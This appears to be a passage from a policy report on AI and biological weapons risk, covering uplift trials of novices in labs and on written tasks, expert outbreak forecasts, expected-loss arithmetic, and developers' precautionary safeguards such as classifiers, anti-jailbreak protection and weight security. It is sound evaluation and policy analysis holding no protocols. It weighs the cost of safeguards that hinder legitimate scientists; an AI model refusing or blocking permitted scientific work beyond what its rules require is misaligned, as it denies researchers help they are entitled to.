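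The government backstop for terrorism insurance is a poor model for AI developers because it supports insurance that potential victims, such as the owners of office buildings, buy for themselves. A backstop for AI developers would protect companies whose own decisions affect the risk. Without required safeguards, it would weaken the incentive to take care that liability is supposed to create. A backstop for hospitals or employers would help people after an outbreak without rewarding careless developers.

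Asilomar's graded rules could transfer to AI more easily, as long as officials are willing to change them. Officials could allow a model with few biological capabilities with few requirements, demand stronger safeguards for a more capable one, and relax either rule if tests showed less danger than they had feared. The tests would have to be relevant to malicious users, though, and a good safety record would be weaker evidence than it was for recombinant DNA. Biologists learned something about accidents from thousands of uneventful experiments, but harmless conversations with a chatbot reveal little about the rare user who wants to start an outbreak.

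That user still needs a laboratory. Laboratories, equipment and biological materials, unlike software, exist in particular places, so officials can license, inspect or withhold them. The 2026 research policy already draws its line between designing an organism on a computer and making it. But the policy applies only to institutions that seek federal funding, so it does not cover attackers, who won't seek it.

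## Controlled experiments on whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

A precautionary rule for AI and biology needs a threshold at which it takes effect. The usual proposal is a set amount of improvement in what people can do with a model compared with the internet alone. Controlled experiments are the main evidence on whether a model has reached that threshold, and their results so far conflict. AI has helped untrained people a great deal with written biology problems, but in the one large laboratory trial, people with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than people without it.

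### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar training and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the internet and AI models, while the control group can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and experts score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more able or more determined than people who don't. Researchers often state uplift as a ratio, so if 12% of people succeed with AI and 8% succeed without it, the uplift is 1.5.

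The harmless tasks used in place of dangerous ones usually leave out stages that might stop a real attacker, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention. But unlike a volunteer paid for a session, an attacker might work for years and learn from each failure.

Trials are also slow. A researcher on the laboratory trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. By the time researchers publish, people can use better models than the ones in the study.

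### Two studies from 2024

RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. According to Chan and colleagues, RAND found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans, that is, no difference so large that chance alone would rarely produce it. OpenAI found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, which was not significant either.

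In OpenAI's study, accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. The difference may be due to chance, but it is consistent with trained people gaining more from AI than novices do. Most later trials have not tested this.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

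Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group, and the scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that represents the skills needed to produce a virus, although the trial used a harmless virus that cannot copy itself. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The table also includes the rates for single tasks from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

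| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (80% against 63%). That comparison is weaker evidence, because those people were not a random sample of everyone who started.

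Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step, with one exception. The models seem to have helped people start and get further, without helping many more of them to finish. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This unplanned analysis deserves some caution, but it uses far more of the data than a comparison based only on the nine people who completed the core sequence.

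Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The companies had an interest in a reassuring result, but advance registration and blind scoring left little room for them to influence it, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating the figures as a worst case. The trial did not test whether anyone could set up a laboratory, obtain materials or carry out a whole project.

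### Wrong advice in the transcripts

A later analysis by researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, casts some doubt on the conclusion many people drew from the result, that hands-on skill is the real barrier. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' chats and notebooks to examine the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any bench work. A language model should have been most useful for this choice, because it needs only a computer.

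In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them seemed to have asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work. But many people had requested several items, of which only some were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

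The higher figure is a generous estimate of how well novices do once they have the right plan, because people who chose correctly may have been better at bench work. Nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with good advice. Still, bad answers from the models seem to have caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. Joe Torres, an author of the original trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

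This affects how long the null result remains reassuring, because people learn manual skills slowly, whereas developers can correct a model's mistakes in its next version. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential errors and cope better with badly worded questions. They conclude that a new trial might find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but only a trial with people can test it.

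### The same question on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger effects in a study without laboratory work. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts without AI, and the novices with AI did better than those experts on three of them.

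The interval lies well above one, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the multiple overstates how capable the novices became. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts their accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The ratio of those figures is 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on a test of virology troubleshooting, while experts scored 22%. Neither score is high, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

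The design was also looser than in the laboratory trial. Ten of the participants, who had no scientific background, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 worked under one condition, usually on a single task. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that some people in the control group used AI elsewhere, which would make the measured uplift too small. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

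Developers have run few trials of their own. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) counts only Anthropic, among seven leading developers, as having reported one, though this evidently leaves out OpenAI's older study of GPT-4. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some of them could also use Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people who had the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group. Anthropic describes such exercises as imperfect substitutes for a real attack, which would also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

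In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot laboratory test in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures, with or without Claude. The pilot found no uplift, but it could hardly have detected any, because even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. The results did give some reason to doubt that novices are helpless in a laboratory.

### Why written results look better

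A written test requires only the right answer, but laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Video can demonstrate these skills better than text, which may be why the participants preferred YouTube to any chatbot.

Experts also write most of the questions in biology tests for AI, using precise terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may leave out the one detail that matters, receive a confident wrong answer and be unable to recognise it. In both 2026 studies, people got less help from the models than they could have. Four in ten of the AI users in the laboratory study never uploaded an image, though a picture of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them.

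An attacker's chance of completing a long task can be much lower than his chance of completing any one stage. Suppose he must complete three stages, and AI raises his chance at the first from 20% to 60% but leaves the others at 20% and 15%. His chance of finishing rises from 0.6% to 1.8%. A test of the first stage alone would suggest that AI had turned a novice into someone who usually succeeds, although he would still fail more than 98% of the time. AI triples his chance of success on either measure, but a regulator who saw only the 60% could easily misjudge the uplift. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different types of study.

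How far tacit knowledge protects the public is still in dispute. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026), argues that people in biosecurity rely too much on this protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only foundational skills. The laboratory trial supports both sides. More than half of the control group learned to grow human cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and supplies.

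### Trials with 2026 models

No randomised laboratory trial with models released in 2026 appears to have reported results by early November. Active Site intends to repeat its study. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published that month, describes a test of its models on 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test measures how well AI agents interpret experimental data, so it cannot show how much they help a person.

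The closest things to newer uplift trials are two exercises run by a developer, Anthropic, and listed in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, the participants were biologists with doctorate-level training but no expertise in weapons. In a virology exercise, participants using Mythos Preview wrote protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The companion summary *RSP Evaluations* reports that nobody produced a complete protocol. In the second exercise, built around a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

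These failure counts compare one model with another, so they show progress between models rather than uplift over using the internet alone. They are also noisy, as the older Opus 4.5 had fewer failures (5.6) than Opus 4.6. But the participants were better chosen than in earlier trials, because a trained biologist is closer to producing a weapon than an undergraduate is.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its next major model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It judged that the model still fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. The newest evidence is therefore largely a developer's assessment of its own product, supported by small trials of written work.

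### What the laboratory result excludes

A null result, meaning a finding of no statistically significant difference, is easy to mistake for a finding that there is no difference. In the laboratory trial, the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. AI might therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

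The pooled estimate of 1.42 (whose upper limit is, coincidentally, also 2.62) is more informative. It makes a fivefold or tenfold uplift very unlikely for novices who used mid-2025 models on tasks like these. METR reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters consulted and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

The same estimate can fairly be described as "no significant effect" or as "probably a modest effect". Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helped at all with a typical task at 85.5%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that nearly reproduces that figure, there is about a 13% chance that AI more than doubled the success rate.

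A trial this small would often miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from the control group's 6.6% to about 12%.

More participants would help, up to a point. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is roughly

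*n* = 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and 8.6 is the constant for a 90% chance of detection with a one-sided 5% test. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group. If only one novice in a thousand could complete the dangerous version of the work unaided, detecting a doubling would take about 26,000 in each group. No laboratory could run that trial, so researchers will always have to infer the uplift for a whole attack from easier tasks.

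The intervals also account only for chance variation in who succeeded, and perhaps for the researchers' choice of tasks. They don't account for better models, trained users, organised groups or attackers who keep trying for longer than eight weeks. A larger trial with the same students and models would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how much those factors matter.

Courts would face the same difficulty. Under the causation formula given earlier, an uplift of 1.42 implies a 30% chance that a successful attack depended on the model, and an uplift of 2.62 implies a 62% chance. Victims need to show a chance above 50%, and the best available trial can't establish whether they meet that threshold.

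### Proof of danger and proof of safety

A regulator that requires safeguards when uplift exceeds a certain ratio, *T*, must also decide who has to prove what. If it demands proof of danger, developers must add safeguards only when the whole interval for uplift lies above *T*. If it demands proof of safety, as the Wingspread Statement would, they must add safeguards unless the whole interval lies below *T*. The table applies both rules to the pooled interval, from 0.74 to 2.62.

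| Highest uplift the regulator will tolerate | Proof of danger required | Proof of safety required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none at all) | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 2 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 3 | No safeguards | No safeguards |

The two rules disagree whenever *T* falls inside the interval. The trial can't settle the question in that case, so the outcome depends on the burden of proof. A wider interval makes disagreement more likely, so the burden of proof also influences whether developers run a trial and how large a trial they will pay for. A developer that must prove safety needs a large trial, while a small, noisy one suits a developer whose model counts as safe by default.

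A large developer could afford to run a controlled laboratory trial if required to. METR puts the cost of one such trial at $1.9 million, similar to that of a leading set of biology test questions, and says most of the cost is fixed. The same requirement would be too expensive for a university group that shares a free design tool. A regulator could require trials only for the most capable models and accept cheaper tests for the rest.

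It could also act on the probability that uplift exceeds *T* instead of using an all-or-nothing standard. If the tolerance were 2 and the rule required safeguards at any probability above 10%, the 13% from the earlier calculation would be just enough to require them. This approach uses more of the evidence than either standard of proof does. But the 13% depends on a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing the data, and a developer required to add safeguards would dispute it.

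### Whether precaution has run ahead of the evidence

In 2025, Anthropic and other developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Sceptics can point out that the best experiment on the question, a laboratory trial published in February 2026, found no significant benefit, and neither did RAND's study, OpenAI's study or Anthropic's own laboratory pilot. The positive results come from written work, and the trial gives good reason to think that written work overstates what people can do in a laboratory.

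Sceptics also reasonably object to the standard of adding safeguards whenever a developer can't rule out uplift. No affordable trial can rule out a small uplift in a rare kind of success, so a developer that follows this standard will add safeguards to every capable model and never remove them. Legitimate scientists will also lose more to these safeguards as models become more useful to them.

The opposing argument is that trial results come too late, because the first laboratory trial to find a large, clear effect will describe models that people have already been using for months. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a regulator that waits for such a finding will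 start work after the danger has risen. METR adds that safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a positive trial before building them will either delay its models or release them unprotected. In the meantime, developers can no longer cite scores on written biology tests as evidence of safety, because models now do better than experts.

METR's post proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Developers would build and test safeguards before any trial showed an urgent need for them. If a trial found a large effect, they could tighten protection on models they already host. The post limits this plan to releases that a developer can reverse. Published weights can't be recalled, so a null result from 2025 is poor support for publishing a model that people will still be using in 2030, with better tools and more practice.

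The timing argument is the better one for narrow filters on a hosted model, because a mistaken precaution does little harm and the developer can undo it. It is much weaker for withholding a model altogether, since a 13% chance of doubled success among novices is weak support for keeping a useful model from hospitals and vaccine laboratories. In either case, the developer or regulator should state beforehand which trial result would justify relaxing the safeguard, as biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA. METR's post gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would help clarify the policy implications. A matching figure for relaxing safeguards, such as an upper limit below 1.5 in two successive trials with current models, would give developers a reason to fund the trials and sceptics a result to hold developers to.

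## Expert forecasts and what they imply for expected losses

A government deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know how likely an outbreak is. Uplift trials can't measure that probability, so researchers ask experts and experienced forecasters to estimate it.

### Forecasting without a record of attacks

Analysts commonly estimate the yearly harm from misuse as *N* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the harm from each success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to cybercrime and to biological attacks. For cybercrime, it can draw on victim surveys, breach reports and tests on simulated networks. Even so, the estimate of worldwide damage the paper uses, about $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

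Nobody has observed any of the three quantities for sophisticated biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues accept that experts can estimate them, but point out that nobody can check the estimates against attacks that have never happened. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical limit for biological risk.

Other industries also rely on expert judgment when accidents are rare. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites nuclear power as a precedent and recommends a procedure in which experts make their estimates alone before discussing them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the chance that the true value lies between them. This reduces overconfidence but can't make up for missing evidence.

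### A fivefold increase in the forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest study of its kind when it came out in 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026.

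The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5%. However, a world in which AI reaches that level early may also differ in other ways, such as having better biological design tools, so the test result alone may not account for the whole increase.

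The study used a different scenario to estimate the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast also assumed that leading models were proprietary, so that nobody could download their weights. It is therefore weak evidence of how well filters would work without that restriction.

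### Later and broader forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) in connection with the laboratory trial of 153 novices. This time they estimated the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, although o3 had already matched the virologists. A quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005%, and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference.

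These forecasters were not the ones in the 2025 study, so nobody necessarily changed their mind. Still, if they had accepted the earlier panel's view of what the test result implied, their median should have been closer to 1.5%. They may have doubted that success on a written test would lead to many more outbreaks.

The trial gave the forecasters some reason to doubt their estimate of the outbreak risk. The median forecaster had expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Three months after the original survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

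Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built an estimate from separate parts instead of asking for a single probability. His model of epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups combines estimates of how many people have both the means and the intent, how likely they are to succeed, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people it would likely kill. He drew these inputs from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and surveys, then asked six experts and five superforecasters for their own estimates.

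| Forecast | Yearly probability before the assumed AI advance | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 study | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, later survey, if a new trial found a fivefold uplift | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The rows in the table cover different events and AI advances, so they aren't repeated measurements of the same quantity. All of them suggest that more capable AI would multiply the risk by between two and seven. The estimates vary more in the level of risk, and Righetti's 90% range for the chance after the advance runs from 0.15% to 13%.

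A survey of AI experts gives much higher figures, but for a category broader than biological weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The 272 participants put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at more than 10% over five years, or about 2% a year, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or severe damage to institutions.

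The same panel gave each of 24 AI risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70%. The categories overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it's doubtful that the participants would all endorse the combined forecast. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The estimates are more useful for ranking AI risks than for estimating losses.

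### From probability to dollars

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare a risk of death with the cost of preventing it. The value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in that risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $141 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.1 million to prevent one expected death. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives $14.1 million as the health department's central estimate. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million.

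The 2025 study's medians then lead to a yearly loss in three steps:

- The increase in probability is 1.5% − 0.3% = 1.2 percentage points.
- Multiplied by 100,000 deaths, this is 1,200 expected deaths a year.
- At $14.1 million each, the expected loss is about $16.9 billion a year.

The table shows the effect of making the increase ten times smaller or larger.

| Increase in yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss a year |
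|---|---|---|
| 0.12 points | 120 | $1.7 billion |
| 1.2 points | 1,200 | $16.9 billion |
| 12 points | 12,000 | $169 billion |

Expected losses depend as much on the death toll as on the probability. The calculation uses 100,000 deaths because that is the minimum in the event's definition, but some outbreaks would kill many more. Righetti's central estimate for an attack that becomes an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths. He estimates a smaller increase in probability than the 2025 study does, but ten times as many additional expected deaths. His figure is 12,000 a year, which he values at about $100 billion.

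The $16.9 billion also leaves out illness, closed businesses and damage to trade. But it is based on the American value of life for every victim, although many would live in countries whose governments use lower values. Reporting the result to the nearest billion would be misleading, but even the lowest figure in the table is large compared with the cost of many safeguards.

### The analyst, the insurer and the precautionary regulator

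A cost-benefit analyst can use these figures without relying on a precautionary principle. In the 2025 study's safeguards scenario, protection and screening lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, which prevents 850 expected deaths and is worth about $12 billion a year. The analyst would support the package if it cost $5 billion. If the reduction were only a tenth as large, she would still pay up to $1.2 billion for it.

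However, she would have to count the harm to medicine against the restrictions. If they delayed treatments and so caused 850 extra deaths a year, they would save no lives on balance. A requirement to keep every leading model proprietary is more likely to cause that many deaths than a narrow filter is.

An insurer has to consider the size of a single loss as well as the average. At the official value of life, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1.41 trillion. Courts don't award damages on that basis, but the figure shows the scale. If the chance of such an outbreak is 1.5% each year, a pool that covered the entire loss would need about $21 billion a year in premiums before expenses. After ten years without an outbreak, it would have saved about $210 billion, or 15% of what it would owe after one. The chance of an outbreak within the first ten years is 14%.

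No private pool could pay such a loss, and the policies now on sale have far lower limits. Even for a policy that pays only $1 billion, the quartiles of the later survey imply expected payments from $50,000 to $10 million a year, and about half the forecasters gave answers that imply payments outside that range.

A regulator who favours precaution would distrust the estimated probability and, because it is uncertain, prefer safeguards that work reasonably well across the whole range of forecasts and that officials can later relax. The regulator might also argue that AI passed the 2025 study's test years before most participants expected, so a plan to begin work only after that result would already have failed.

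Regulators in other industries set numerical limits on risk, but some of those limits would permit a risk this large. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. If the 1,200 expected deaths were spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's yearly risk would rise by about one in 6.7 million. That increase falls within the limit on individual risk, even though 100,000 people might die at once.

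Koessler and colleagues recommend using estimates of total risk to inform decisions about AI but not to determine them, because the estimates are still highly unreliable. They would use the estimates mainly to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. A developer can test for a capability more reliably than it can estimate the probability of a disaster, and testing leaves it less room to produce a conveniently low answer.

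### Reasons to distrust the forecasts

Small samples are a weakness, since another 46 experts might give a somewhat different median. A bigger weakness is probably that even a survey of thousands would not show whether the people near 0.005% or those near 1% were right.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. The 2025 study recruited partly from biosecurity think tanks and AI-biosecurity workshops, and people who consider the danger serious are more likely to work in biosecurity. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives such risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

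Selection bias can be large. Before a Harvard event on the risk of human extinction or disempowerment by AI, the audience's median estimate of that risk was about 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, though the wording and timing of the questions also differed. In the 2025 biological study, superforecasters gave similar answers to the specialists, which offers some reassurance that the study's estimates don't merely reflect specialists' worries.

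Forecasters also have little chance to learn from their mistakes about rare disasters. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of an outbreak at 0.3% and another at 0.03%. The first estimate implies a 97% chance of ten years without an outbreak and the second a 99.7% chance, so ten quiet years would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

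Experts have a mixed record on related questions. In a 2005 survey, they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, but that forecast is too broad to show much about their skill at predicting epidemics. More recently, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would master written virology and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. These errors are in opposite directions, so there is no simple way to correct the outbreak forecast.

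It is also unclear whose judgment to prefer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says it is an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate AI's contribution to technical tasks. Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial best, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it, compared with the virologists' 30% and 40%. The comparison covers only 17 virologists and one trial, so it is modest evidence that general forecasting skill is more useful than specialist knowledge.

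Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen, could affect every conditional forecast. Someone who has just answered 0.3% may find 1.5% a natural adjustment and 15% absurd, whatever the evidence. In the later survey, forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's answers, and their estimates converged, which may partly reflect learning, though people can also converge on a wrong answer.

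Using medians can also understate expected loss. If five forecasters answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is about 1.3%. An analyst who trusts all five equally should use the average, which gives an expected loss more than four times as large as the median does. Almost 80% of that average comes from the one person who answered 5%, so the choice of participants matters even more.

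### Deciding with a poor estimate

Despite these objections, a government still has to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. If it rejects the safeguard because the probability is unknown, it acts as though the benefit were smaller than the cost. If it states that assumption, other people can at least challenge it.

Officials can also start with a programme's cost and calculate how much it must reduce the risk to pay for itself. Preventing an outbreak with 100,000 deaths is worth $1.41 trillion, so a programme that costs *C* dollars a year must lower the yearly probability of such an outbreak by at least *C*/1.41 trillion. That is about one in 14,000 for a programme costing $100 million a year, one in 1,400 for $1 billion and one in 140 for $10 billion.

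The 2025 study's estimate for the full package of safeguards is a reduction of about one in 118. A $100 million programme with that effect would be worthwhile even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, but a $10 billion programme would not be if the estimate were only 20% too high. The case for inexpensive safeguards is therefore much less sensitive to errors in the forecasts than the case for measures that cost as much as the largest public health programmes.

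Some disagreements are too large for this method to settle. Eliminating the entire risk of a human-caused outbreak, including laboratory accidents, would be worth about $2.8 billion a year at the later survey's median of 0.2%, but only $70 million a year at its lower quartile of 0.005%. Someone who accepts the lower estimate could reasonably reject even the $100 million programme, unless they expected an outbreak to kill far more than 100,000 people.

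## What AI developers have done in the name of precaution

Some leading AI developers adopted safeguards against biological misuse before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous. They write their own precautionary rules, test their own models and decide for themselves what the results require.

### Thresholds and safeguards

A developer first describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests whether it has that capability. If it does, the developer must add stronger safeguards or withhold the model.

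Tests are often inconclusive, so the rule also needs a default for unclear results. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread Statement recommends, but the developer also judges whether it has met that burden.

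Anthropic's policy set out safety levels. At Level 2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and protected the models' weights against opportunistic theft. Level 3 was meant to withstand sophisticated attackers other than states. It added classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

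The Level 3 filters were designed to block extended help with a whole weapons project, beyond what people could already do without a language model, rather than single facts that anyone can look up. This is a sensible way to keep a precaution proportionate, because blocking textbook facts inconveniences students and barely hinders an attacker.

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI must then add safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

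### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic first used the Level 3 protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them earlier, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, but because the model did better on tests, the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with a basic technical education to develop such weapons.

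Anthropic gave two reasons for concentrating on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and laboratory equipment and materials have become cheaper and easier to obtain, which removes some of the obstacles that used to protect the public. The company placed the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about how large the danger was.

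OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the system had reached the High threshold but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that this was the first OpenAI launch treated this way. Fortune (2025) quoted a defender of the decision who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards.

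Manson's scheme for comparing precautionary principles fits both decisions.

| | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Attacks with the most dangerous kinds of weapon | The company can't rule out that the model would help people with basic training | Narrow filters, monitoring and tighter security for the weights |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Severe biological harm | No definitive evidence, but steady improvement in models already close to the threshold | Refusals and expert review of suspicious requests |

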